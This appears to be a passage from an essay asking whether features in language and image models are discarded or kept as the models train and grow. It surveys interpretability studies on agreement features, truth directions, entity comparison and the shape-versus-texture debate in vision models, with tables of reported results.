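Here dᵢ is the feature's direction and d̂ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. D is 1 if the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1/2 if it shares its direction with one other feature of equal length. The sum of D over all features fell and then rose again around the turning point. Rotating all the features together would have left this sum unchanged, so the features' lengths or the angles between them must have changed too. Ge and colleagues suggest that the network compressed its initialisation features to make room for new ones.

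If only a feature's direction changes during training, the feature still responds to the same inputs and has the same effect on the output, so it counts as kept.

Crosscoders are poorly suited to checking whether a feature still responds to the same inputs, because they calculate one strength for each feature from all the snapshots together. If a feature's response changes during training, the crosscoder may split it into several features. Ge and colleagues found three features for long stretches of repeated text, each present during a different part of training. Larger dictionaries produced more of these features, but after step 2,000 each snapshot had almost exactly one. Someone counting dictionary entries would conclude that the model kept dropping this concept, when it was probably only refining it.

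### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues asked which features matter for a particular task, again making verbs agree with their subjects. They studied three open models with about a billion parameters each, and chose checkpoints where accuracy or the middle layer's activations had changed sharply. They identified the checkpoints by the number of tokens the model had read:

| Model | Checkpoints (tokens read) |
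|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. The checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens are roughly steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found in the smaller Pythia.

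At each checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues picked the ten features with the largest indirect effect, which estimates how much removing a feature would hurt the model's answers. They described each feature from the texts that activated it most. The annotators did not see at which checkpoints the feature mattered. For some of the features in Pythia-1B, the numbers below show how each feature's total effect was divided among three checkpoints.

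| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular words and word endings generally lose importance during training, while detectors for grammatical categories gain it. OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period. Some individual features did not follow this trend. The "man" feature nearly vanished at 4 billion tokens but later returned, so a study that stopped there would have recorded it as dropped. The detector for regular plurals had lost almost all its influence by the end, even though it is grammatical.

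Features also changed after accuracy had levelled off. Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement stayed roughly stable between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. The most important features were mostly the same at both checkpoints, but many others mattered at only one. This is close to the evidence the pessimist needs, because the earlier network was about as successful at the task but relied partly on different features.

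The method may exaggerate the difference. Bayazit and colleagues used the standard crosscoder penalty, which can split one shared concept into two features that each seem to belong to a single checkpoint. They also set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so a share of 0.00 may hide a small effect. The crosscoder also captured the final network less well. When they replaced the network's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.54 at 286 billion tokens but only 0.03 at 1 billion, though part of this gap arises because the early network already predicts badly. The crosscoder may therefore have missed successors to the lost features in the final network.

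A detector can also lose its importance for a task without disappearing. Xu and colleagues found that features for single tokens in Pythia-410M often persisted throughout training. This is compatible with Bayazit and colleagues' result, because they tracked the effect of features on grammatical agreement, while Xu and colleagues tracked what features respond to.

After training on 6 billion tokens, BLOOM, a multilingual model, had separate detectors for some languages, including one for the main verb in English sentences. Bayazit and colleagues report that such detectors later merged into cross-lingual ones. To measure this, they found the ten most important features for number agreement in each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens but was much higher at 341 billion, although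 accuracy was similar at both.

Hindi and Arabic stayed more separate, and most of what Hindi shared with the others was punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues point out that agreement is more complex in these languages. For example, a Hindi verb may agree with its object. At least one feature was an exception to the trend: a detector for plural nouns in six languages had 83% of its effect at 6 billion tokens and only 3% at the end of training. The overlap shows that languages came to rely on the same features, but not that the old detectors merged, because new shared features may have formed alongside them and replaced them.

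Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of checkpoints could affect their conclusions, and that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret. They add that describing features is somewhat subjective, that agreement tests cover little of real language, and that effects estimated from gradients may not be causal. They warn against mistaking features for stable or humanlike concepts.

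### Phases that all the models share

Changes inside a few models might be specific to those models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) looked for a common pattern in what models predict. They compared the models' predictions with those of n-grams, which estimate the probability of a word from how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in the training text. A 1-gram uses only how common the word is. After "The keys to the cabinet", a 2-gram uses only "cabinet", so it can't use "keys" to predict "are".

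Michaelov and colleagues compared 1,418 checkpoints from Pythia models of every size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, GPT-2 models, and small models they trained themselves. The small models included transformers, Mamba models and a modern kind of recurrent network, all trained on the same texts in the same order. For each checkpoint, the researchers calculated how closely its probabilities for words in ordinary sentences matched those from n-grams of length one to five.

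All the models' predictions came to resemble 1-grams, then 2-grams, then longer n-grams, moving away from the shorter ones in the process. Larger models moved further away.

Because these measures overlap, Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicted each model's probabilities from word frequency, 5-grams and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. In the first phase the weight on frequency rose sharply, and when it peaked the three factors explained 86% to 98% of the variation. In the second phase the weight on frequency fell while the weight on 5-grams rose, and in the third the weights began to settle. Late in training, models still gave common words more probability than the 5-grams warranted.

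Evidence from inside the networks suggests that older information remains even when their outputs change in a sequence that resembles a series of theories, each replaced by a better one. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found that Pythia-1B's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at training step 128 and then moved away. Probes could still read word frequency from the model's activations long afterwards.

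*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports something similar for pairs of words. A small part of the network still reproduces 2-gram predictions long after the full model has stopped making them, and its match with 2-grams peaks more than 2,000 steps after the full model's. Reproducing these predictions takes more parameters later in training, perhaps because the network has partly adapted the original parameters to make finer predictions.

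The early predictions were based on word frequencies, which are real facts about the text. A model that goes beyond them uses more informative facts. The ether is a poor comparison because it turned out not to exist.

### Which features were dropped, rebuilt or kept

The clearest candidates for dropped features are those present at initialisation, but losing them does not support the pessimist's argument, because the network had them before it had any success. Better candidates are features that helped a competent network and later stopped helping. Bayazit and colleagues list seven important features as specific to Pythia-1B at 4 billion training tokens. Four of these had less than 5% of their effect at 286 billion tokens. One of the four detected regular plurals and another detected multi-word nouns. The final network had what look like narrower relatives of both, for plural nouns in technical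 writing and for multi-word names, so I would provisionally call these two rebuilt. The two remaining candidates are a full-stop detector and a feature that the annotators could not interpret.

The features that replaced one another in Pythia-160M's agreement task were also rebuilt, as were BLOOM's single-language detectors where shared detectors took over their function. Most of Pythia-160M's emergent features were kept, including those that only changed direction, and so was the information about word frequencies and word pairs. Outright loss therefore seems rare after a network begins to succeed, and rebuilding fairly common. However, the estimate of persistence comes from one layer of one small model, and it measures whether features were present, not whether the network used them.

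### Whether a checkpoint counts as a successful predecessor

Laudan counted a theory as successful only if it made confirmed predictions and worked across a broad range of phenomena. The earliest checkpoints do not meet this standard, since Pythia-1B was barely better than chance at agreement after 128 million training tokens.

A network can perform poorly even when its features are accurate. He et al. trained probes on Pythia-6.9B's last layer to identify whether a subject was singular or plural. By training step 512, the probes were almost always right, while the model's answers were still at chance. The network had the relevant information, but its output matrix did not yet convert it into correct answers. Eighteenth-century chemical atomism was similarly right that atoms exist but had little success.

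Later checkpoints are better candidates for successful predecessors, for the tasks they have mastered. At 4 billion tokens, Pythia-1B was right more than 90% of the time on agreement, and the test did not depend on its having seen the particular sentences before. Its training was unfinished, but when training ends is partly up to the researchers. Michaelov and colleagues stopped their own small models after 4,000 steps. A checkpoint that performs well is therefore much like a finished model trained on less text.

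Features that come and go during training are still a weak basis for an induction, because the 32 snapshots of a Pythia model are stages of one training run, not 32 independent attempts to model language. Adding more runs helps less than one might expect, since the models that Michaelov and colleagues studied all passed through the same phases. Their 1,418 checkpoints are strong evidence that models typically develop this way, but not 1,418 separate cases of a successful model giving way to a better one.

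The dependence between checkpoints also weakens the evidence that features persist. Each checkpoint inherits its weights from the one before, so a feature can survive simply because nothing has disturbed it. Finding the same feature in a separately trained model is stronger evidence, because that model had to learn it again from random weights.

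## Small and large language models that solve the same task differently

Suppose a small and a large model can both do a task. If the large model does it without a feature that the small one uses, scale has in effect replaced that feature. If the large model uses the same feature along with new ones, scale has only added features. The pessimistic induction depends on replacement, because addition shows that the small model was incomplete but not that its features represent nothing real. Finding a new feature in a large model is therefore not enough to support the induction.

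### Comparing countries in OLMo-2

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied how language models answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model could recall the two areas and compare them, which gives the correct answer, Brazil. It could instead pick the country mentioned more often in its training text. For OLMo-2, a family of open language models, that is France, with about 212 million mentions to Brazil's 67 million. A model could also pick whichever country the question names first, which gives France if France comes first.

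To find out which method a model was using, Chan and colleagues recorded its choice for every pair of countries, in both orders. They then fitted a regression to predict those choices:

P(model picks country 1) = σ(b + w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are how many times the model has seen each country's name so far in training, v₁ and v₂ are the countries' true areas, and σ converts the total into a probability. The constant b captures any preference for the first or second position, because preferences for particular countries cancel out when each pair appears in both orders. At each checkpoint, the researchers removed one of the three terms at a time and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices. They called the term whose removal worsened the predictions most the dominant one.

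In all four sizes of OLMo-2, frequency mattered most at the start, but position soon mattered more. The 13B and 32B models (13 and 32 billion parameters) later switched to comparing areas, while the 1B and 7B models kept using position until the end of training.

| Model | Accuracy after 9 billion tokens | Final accuracy | Area becomes important |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% | 61% | never |
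| OLMo-2 7B | 67% | 65% | never |
| OLMo-2 13B | 67% | 74% | about 1 trillion tokens |
| OLMo-2 32B | 56% | 85% | about 400 billion tokens |

A model that answered only by position would be right exactly half the time, since each pair appears in both orders. The 1B model stayed between 44% and 55% from about 100 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens. The 7B model's final 65% means that its choices also depended on the countries. Frequency probably contributed, because larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). This correlation also makes the test less precise, because frequency can partly stand in for area when one removes area from the regression. A small drop therefore does not prove that the model ignores area.

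The position method never had any success to explain, so its disappearance from the larger models does not support the pessimist. Frequency is a better example for the pessimist. With a correlation of 0.62, always choosing the more frequently mentioned country would be right for roughly 70% of pairs, if both quantities are close to normally distributed on a log scale. The method also tracks something real, but not what the question asks about, which Votsis would call mistargeting. The early preference for frequent names does not seem to be partial knowledge of the answers. Chan and colleagues tested the 32B model on nine kinds of comparison, each in two directions. At the first checkpoint, frequency dominated in eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller, earlier or otherwise lesser item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong.

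By the end of training, the 32B model picked the right country in both orders for 78% of pairs, and position hardly mattered. It still used a shortcut on other questions. When asked which of two universities had more students, it chose whichever was named first, in both orders, for 37% of pairs. It also may not have fully replaced frequency with area. Chan and colleagues trained their own models with 163 million parameters, and even late in training these were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

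Those small models are much smaller than OLMo-2 1B, but they can still learn the right method if their training text includes enough example comparisons. With no examples added, they settled on position, as OLMo-2 1B did. When examples made up 0.1% of the text, they went through all three phases, and at 1% they moved straight from frequency to area. When the researchers repeated the 1% test with a fifth of the country pairs left out, area became about as important for those pairs as for the others, so the model had not simply memorised the comparisons.

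This is good evidence that models of different sizes end up with different methods. But the regression describes a model's answers rather than its activations, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether anything inside the network represents frequency. The 32B model might still have a feature for frequency and use it for other purposes. I would therefore say that one method has replaced another, and that one feature may have replaced another too.

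### Truth in three sizes of LLaMA

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and plotted the models' activations along the two directions of greatest variation. In the 7B model, statements about numbers clustered by wording, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth.

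The pattern in the 13B model is what we would expect if the direction represented whether the first number is bigger. When it is, a "larger than" statement is true and a "smaller than" statement is false. Such a feature would be accurate and useful, but it would not represent whether the statement is true.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the 13B and 70B models used these directions. They added a direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary and checked whether the model labelled them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones. A direction derived from both kinds of number statement scored 0.26 in the 13B model and 0.66 in the 70B model. With a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations, the scores were 0.85 and 0.81. The larger model's advantage therefore depended on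 which statements the researchers used to derive the direction.

The larger models may still represent the surface features, because the plots display only what varies most in the activations. When Marks and Tegmark looked at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the main directions sometimes reflected the word itself, such as "China", whether or not the statement was true. The 13B model's representations also changed from layer to layer as it processed a single input. In its early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association (Beijing and China go together) and that later layers give more weight to a more abstract property. If so,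 the narrower feature is a step towards the more general one within the same network.

Later work supports part of this picture. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the published probes with classifiers trained only on the wording of the statements, without access to any language model. The table shows how accurate each was on a type of statement it had not been trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13B probe | 70B probe |
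|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with negations | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes found something beyond wording. In the third row, the 13B probe was nearly always wrong, as expected if the directions are opposite, but the 70B probe did little better than guessing, which is weak support for a common direction in the largest model. In the last row, the larger model did much worse than the smaller one. Garg also found that wording alone was enough to sort new "larger than" statements into true and false with 99% accuracy. A clean separation in a plot of such statements is therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth.

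A single direction may also be too simple to describe how models represent truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) starts from a 2024 result by Bürger and colleagues that models represent truth similarly for affirmative and negated statements, but that this representation requires several dimensions. Truth directions also don't seem to appear at a fixed model size. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports them for most tasks in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, although negation affected the probes in one case. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) covers models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and reports weaker separation in the smaller ones.

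Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, produced a truth direction even in a transformer with one layer. In its training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so telling them apart helped predict the text that followed. The network first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false. The LLaMA models therefore probably differ in degree, with a general truth feature becoming more prominent with scale, which is addition or at most rebuilding.

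### Features that small models lack

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for size thresholds in the Pythia models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-12B's activations for 26,074 exam questions and labelled its features by subject. They then rotated the smaller models' activations to match the 12B model's as closely as possible and counted how many of the labelled features became active. Models below 200 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of them, while the 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%. The share of philosophy-related features that were active, including one labelled "Ethical and Philosophical Concepts", rose by 83 percentage points at the same size.

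Ge and colleagues found many features in Pythia-160M, including some that helped with grammatical agreement, so these numbers do not mean that the smaller models had hardly any. Every feature in Sawmya and colleagues' dictionary came from the 12B model, so their method can detect features that larger models gain but not features that only smaller models have. The sudden jump may also partly reflect how well each model's activations could be aligned with the 12B model's.

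Why would a small model lack a feature that would help it? Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give an answer based on competition for space. They analysed a simplified network that learns several tasks at once and has room for N features. Each feature has a utility:

u = π × λ

A feature's utility is πλ, where π is how often the task occurs and λ is how much the feature contributes to it. The best solution for a network with room for N features is to keep the N with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and a rare one 10%, and each task has two features, which contribute 1 and 0.25. The utilities are 0.9 and 0.225 for the common task's features and 0.1 and 0.025 for the rare task's. A network with room for two features keeps both of the common task's features, and a network with room for three adds the better feature of the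 rare task.

In this model, a larger network has all of the smaller one's features and more. However, Huang and colleagues gave each task its own separate set of features, so no feature could replace another. The theorem shows that lack of space is enough to explain why small models miss some features, but it doesn't show how often large models replace the features that small models have.

The same competition explains how small models lose features during training. When a batch includes examples of a rare task, a small model begins to encode the task, but updates for common tasks overwrite the change before the next examples arrive. A larger model has room to learn the common tasks thoroughly, and once it has, they produce only weak updates. It therefore keeps more of what it learned about the rare task and can build on that when it sees the next examples.

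Huang and colleagues tested this by adding two artificial tasks to the training text of OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters: comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and modular addition. Only the larger models learned the versions that appeared less often, and they performed well on examples they had not seen. They also contained more of the relevant features, including the sines and cosines previously found in smaller networks that do modular addition. Models learned the comparison task less well when the same number of examples appeared with longer gaps between them.

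A small model can therefore lose an accurate feature just because other features are more useful to it overall. This undermines the assumption that when a network drops a feature, the feature probably tracked nothing real. It also suggests that a small model could lack a moral distinction that rarely comes up in text, even if that distinction is as sound as the ones the model has.

### When larger models generalise less

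So far, larger models have mostly used more general features. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, found the opposite in an experiment on categories. People who learn that robins have a certain kind of bone will expect sparrows to have it too, but not whales. To test for this pattern, the researchers made up eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, so that closer relatives shared more properties. They added sentences about these properties to the continued training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. One further property, P, appeared with only one entity. They then measured how much more likely the model was to assign P to that entity's closest relative than to assign it properties of more distant entities:

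advantage = log p(P | relative) − average of log p(C | relative)

Here each C is a property that appeared with one entity from another category. For a fixed amount of training data, the advantage tended to shrink as models grew. It was largest in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and larger in OLMo 2 1B than in the 7B version. Larger Pythia models memorised the individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that this made categories less necessary. By contrast, models trained on more ordinary text beforehand generalised better.

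The larger models' smaller advantage does not mean that categories give way to a list of facts as models grow, which would be replacement in the wrong direction. The comparison across sizes rests on the models' predictions, and the larger models' caution was not a mistake, because the training text never stated that the relative had property P. The experiment also made memorising easy, with only eight entities and the same facts in every batch for 5,000 steps. Huang and colleagues' tasks had thousands of examples, some of them very rare, and there the larger models were better at finding the general rule. The method a model adopts seems to depend on both its size and how easily it can store the individual cases.

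### Grammar and impossible languages

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models depend less on grammar and more on meaning. They trained existing models further on "impossible languages", versions of English altered by rules that no human language follows. They then compared the models' perplexity on altered and ordinary English. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. The table gives the percentage increase in perplexity from ordinary to altered English.

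| Change to the text | GPT-2 (0.1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second token moved to the front | 30.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Singular or plural marker placed four words after the verb | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Tokens shuffled at random | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |

Larger models did better with the first two changes, which follow a rule. But GPT-2 was also trained on far less text, at most 3 billion tokens by Jia and colleagues' figures, compared with 9 trillion for Llama and 18 trillion for Qwen. The smallest Qwen model did better than a Llama model six times its size, so size cannot account for most of the difference. The Qwen models are a fairer comparison because they were all trained on the same amount of text. Among them, the gap for the first two changes narrowed only slightly with size.

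A model can cope with altered grammar and still use grammatical features. Jia and colleagues switched off parts of the models layer by layer. The lower layers, which they associate with grammar, mattered about as much in larger models as in smaller ones, while switching off higher layers had much less effect in larger models. The marker in the second row of the table also depends on whether the verb is singular or plural. A model must still track grammatical number to predict the marker well four words later, so its success suggests that it kept this feature and learned a new place to apply it.

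## Texture and shape in image classifiers

The best-known candidate for a discarded feature is texture in computer vision. Early image classifiers seemed to recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or skin, while some later and much larger ones seemed to rely on shape, as people do. If so, a feature that helped the early networks succeed was replaced by a better one.

### The cue-conflict test

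Most early classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, so each unit in the first layers responds to a small patch. Researchers usually trained them on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A common view was that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this view with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In one, elephant skin fills the outline of a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for this image, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

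The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on the icon of a category. An answer counted only if it matched the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that gave 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 other answers would have a shape bias of 20/80, or 25%. People scored 95.9%, while AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. AlexNet is the oldest and least accurate of the four networks, so at first, better networks relied more on texture.

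Texture was also useful. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on a stylised version of ImageNet. They repainted every photograph in the style of a random painting so that texture no longer indicated the object. The network's shape bias was 81%, but it classified only 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the standard network. Part of this loss may come from the difference between paintings and photographs. A different network, restricted to windows 9 pixels wide, still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Local patterns, such as the texture of elephant skin, evidently carry a lot of accurate information about objects.

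### Why later models scored higher

Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a shape bias of 87%, the highest for any vision model at the time. Their model is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from any of them. It has about 860 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and was trained on about 4 billion images before its final training on ImageNet. Because it differs from ResNet-50 in architecture, data and size, this result cannot show which of these differences mattered.

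Other experiments help separate the causes. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik et al., 2024) tested versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) used image generators as classifiers. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat et al., 2025) trained a ResNet-50 on images that started out blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clearer, roughly as human sight develops from birth.

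| Model | What differs from the original ResNet-50 | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | nothing | 22% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised ImageNet | images | 81% |
| ResNet-50 trained on gradually clearer images | images | 90% (34% without the gradual change) |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | captions, images | 21% |
| CLIP with a large vision transformer | captions, images, architecture, size | 60% |
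| The same transformer after further training on ImageNet | images, architecture, size | 32% |
| 22-billion-parameter vision transformer | images, architecture, size | 87% |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | objective, images, architecture, size | 93% |
| People | | 96% |

ResNet-50 reached shape biases of 81% and 90% without any extra parameters, so a high shape bias doesn't require a larger network. Size doesn't guarantee one either, since Gavrikov and colleagues measured about 57% for a CLIP model with 8 billion parameters and over 62% for a related one with 5 billion. The CLIP model with a ResNet-50 shows that training on captions isn't enough. Architecture seems to matter. In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a much higher shape bias in convolutional networks with very large filters than in those with small ones. The training objective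 may matter as well, since all three generators that Jaini and colleagues tested scored above 90%, although they were smaller than the 22-billion-parameter transformer and were trained on less data.

The shift towards shape is poor evidence that networks discard texture as they grow, because it depends heavily on what their training rewards and can reverse. When CLIP's transformer received further training on ImageNet, its shape bias fell from 60% to 32%.

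Models that answer questions about images also keep information about texture. Those that Gavrikov and colleagues tested mostly scored between 53% and 74%. By changing only the wording of the question, the researchers could move the shape bias as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. More recently, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision models still mostly follow texture on a small cue-conflict test, and that training with language shifts them towards shape. (Whether vision and language models grow more alike in general is a separate question.)

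### Did the early networks rely on texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the starting point of this account with three objections to the cue-conflict test. First, its textures include colours and fragments of shape. Second, the textures cover the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category a stronger signal. Third, human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

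The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when texture and shape conflict. Burgert and colleagues measured how much a network depends on each cue by weakening one at a time in ordinary photographs. They smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture. They cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of names. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that the networks and the people kept.

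| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without texture but lost nearly three quarters of it when the fine shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that early networks relied mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test made this look like reliance on texture.

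The comparison is not quite even, because by the study's own measures smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the fine shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy more. ResNet-50 also lost 20% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed, while people lost 2%, so it still depended on texture more than they did. But the same kind of smoothing greatly reduced the accuracy of networks trained on aerial and satellite images, so the filter does remove something a network can depend on.

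If Burgert and colleagues are right, heavy reliance on local shape is the candidate for a discarded feature, but that reliance only weakened. The modern ResNet-50, which has the same architecture and size as the basic one, still lost over a third of its accuracy when the researchers disrupted local shape. Some of its improvement on this test may not reflect a change in features, because modern training often hides parts of images, which could prepare a network for shuffled ones.

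*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the shape-bias score itself. A model that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers scores 80%, the same as one that gives 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise when a model gets worse at using texture without getting better at using shape. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet labels, only 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. The other three quarters would not have counted towards the score.

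They made new images that each show only one cue, and measured how high the correct label came in a model's ranking:

sensitivity = average of 1/rank

A label ranked first contributes 1, and one ranked tenth contributes 0.1. ResNet-50's texture preference, which is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of its texture and shape sensitivities, was 0.49 on these images and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The 0.49 depends on which objects the researchers chose, because the two sets show different kinds of objects, such as clocks in the shape images and strawberries in the texture images.

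Their comparison between models matters more for the pessimist's argument. Among 32 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern within two families of large vision models, though they tested only a few models from each. If better models had discarded texture, they should have been less sensitive to it.

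### What the newer models added

Some newer models are much better at recognising how the parts of an object fit together. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Since both images contain the same pieces, a model has to use the arrangement to tell the images apart. It gets credit only if it names both objects correctly. Random guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time.

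ResNet-50 succeeded on 17% of pairs, and a vision transformer trained on labelled images succeeded on 24%. SigLIP, a transformer of similar design trained on images and captions, succeeded on 78%, although the two transformers had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (75% and 76%). Two models can therefore classify ordinary photographs about equally well but differ greatly in their ability to use shape. Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but hardly improved success on the pairs.

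Doshi and colleagues also tested how DINOv2, one of the better models, uses the arrangement of an image's pieces. When they let patches in its middle layers exchange information only with close neighbours, its score dropped sharply. In another high-scoring model, the early layers gave similar representations to images made of the same pieces, whatever the images depicted, but the last layers' representations depended on the object. These networks still take in local information, and their later layers use it to identify the whole object.

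Models therefore seem to keep texture as a feature rather than drop it. Texture influences some models' answers less when it conflicts with shape, and the better models have also become sensitive to overall arrangement.

Even that addition may partly come from using old information better. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on black silhouettes, which have no texture inside the outline, and found that 34, including many recent commercial systems, were more accurate than people. They used probes for older networks, which could not answer in words. With a probe, ResNet-50 matched people's most common answer on 71% of silhouettes and CLIP on 74%, a difference well within the margin of error for 80 images. Geirhos and colleagues had found that convolutional networks' own answers were much less accurate than people's on silhouettes, so ResNet-50 may have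 represented shape without making much use of it.

Current models do not recognise all kinds of shape reliably. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a large figure formed by many small cues. GPT-5.5 recognised the figure in 18% of 60 images and Qwen3.7-Plus in 30%, while the two people who saw the same images averaged 67%.

### Edges and curves

The most durable visual features seem to be the simplest. Since AlexNet, researchers have often found units in the first layers of image networks that respond to edges at particular angles, and units in slightly deeper layers that respond to curves. The best-studied curve detectors are in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders recovered features that closely match the known curve neurons, as well as curve features for angles that no single neuron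 covered.

*Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) offers some contrary evidence. It looked for single neurons in VGG-16 that could tell straight edges from random noise, and concluded that the second layer had not learned to represent edges. But a network can represent edges without dedicated neurons, as InceptionV1 does for some curves.

These features may last because the world requires them or because the architecture favours them. The architecture clearly contributes, since a filter a few pixels wide can detect little except edges, spots and contrasts of colour. But a filter with random weights becomes an edge detector through training on photographs, presumably because the boundaries of objects appear as sudden changes in brightness. Neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys also respond to edges, but each neuron, like a filter, receives input from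 only a small part of the scene, so this similarity doesn't settle whether the world requires these features.

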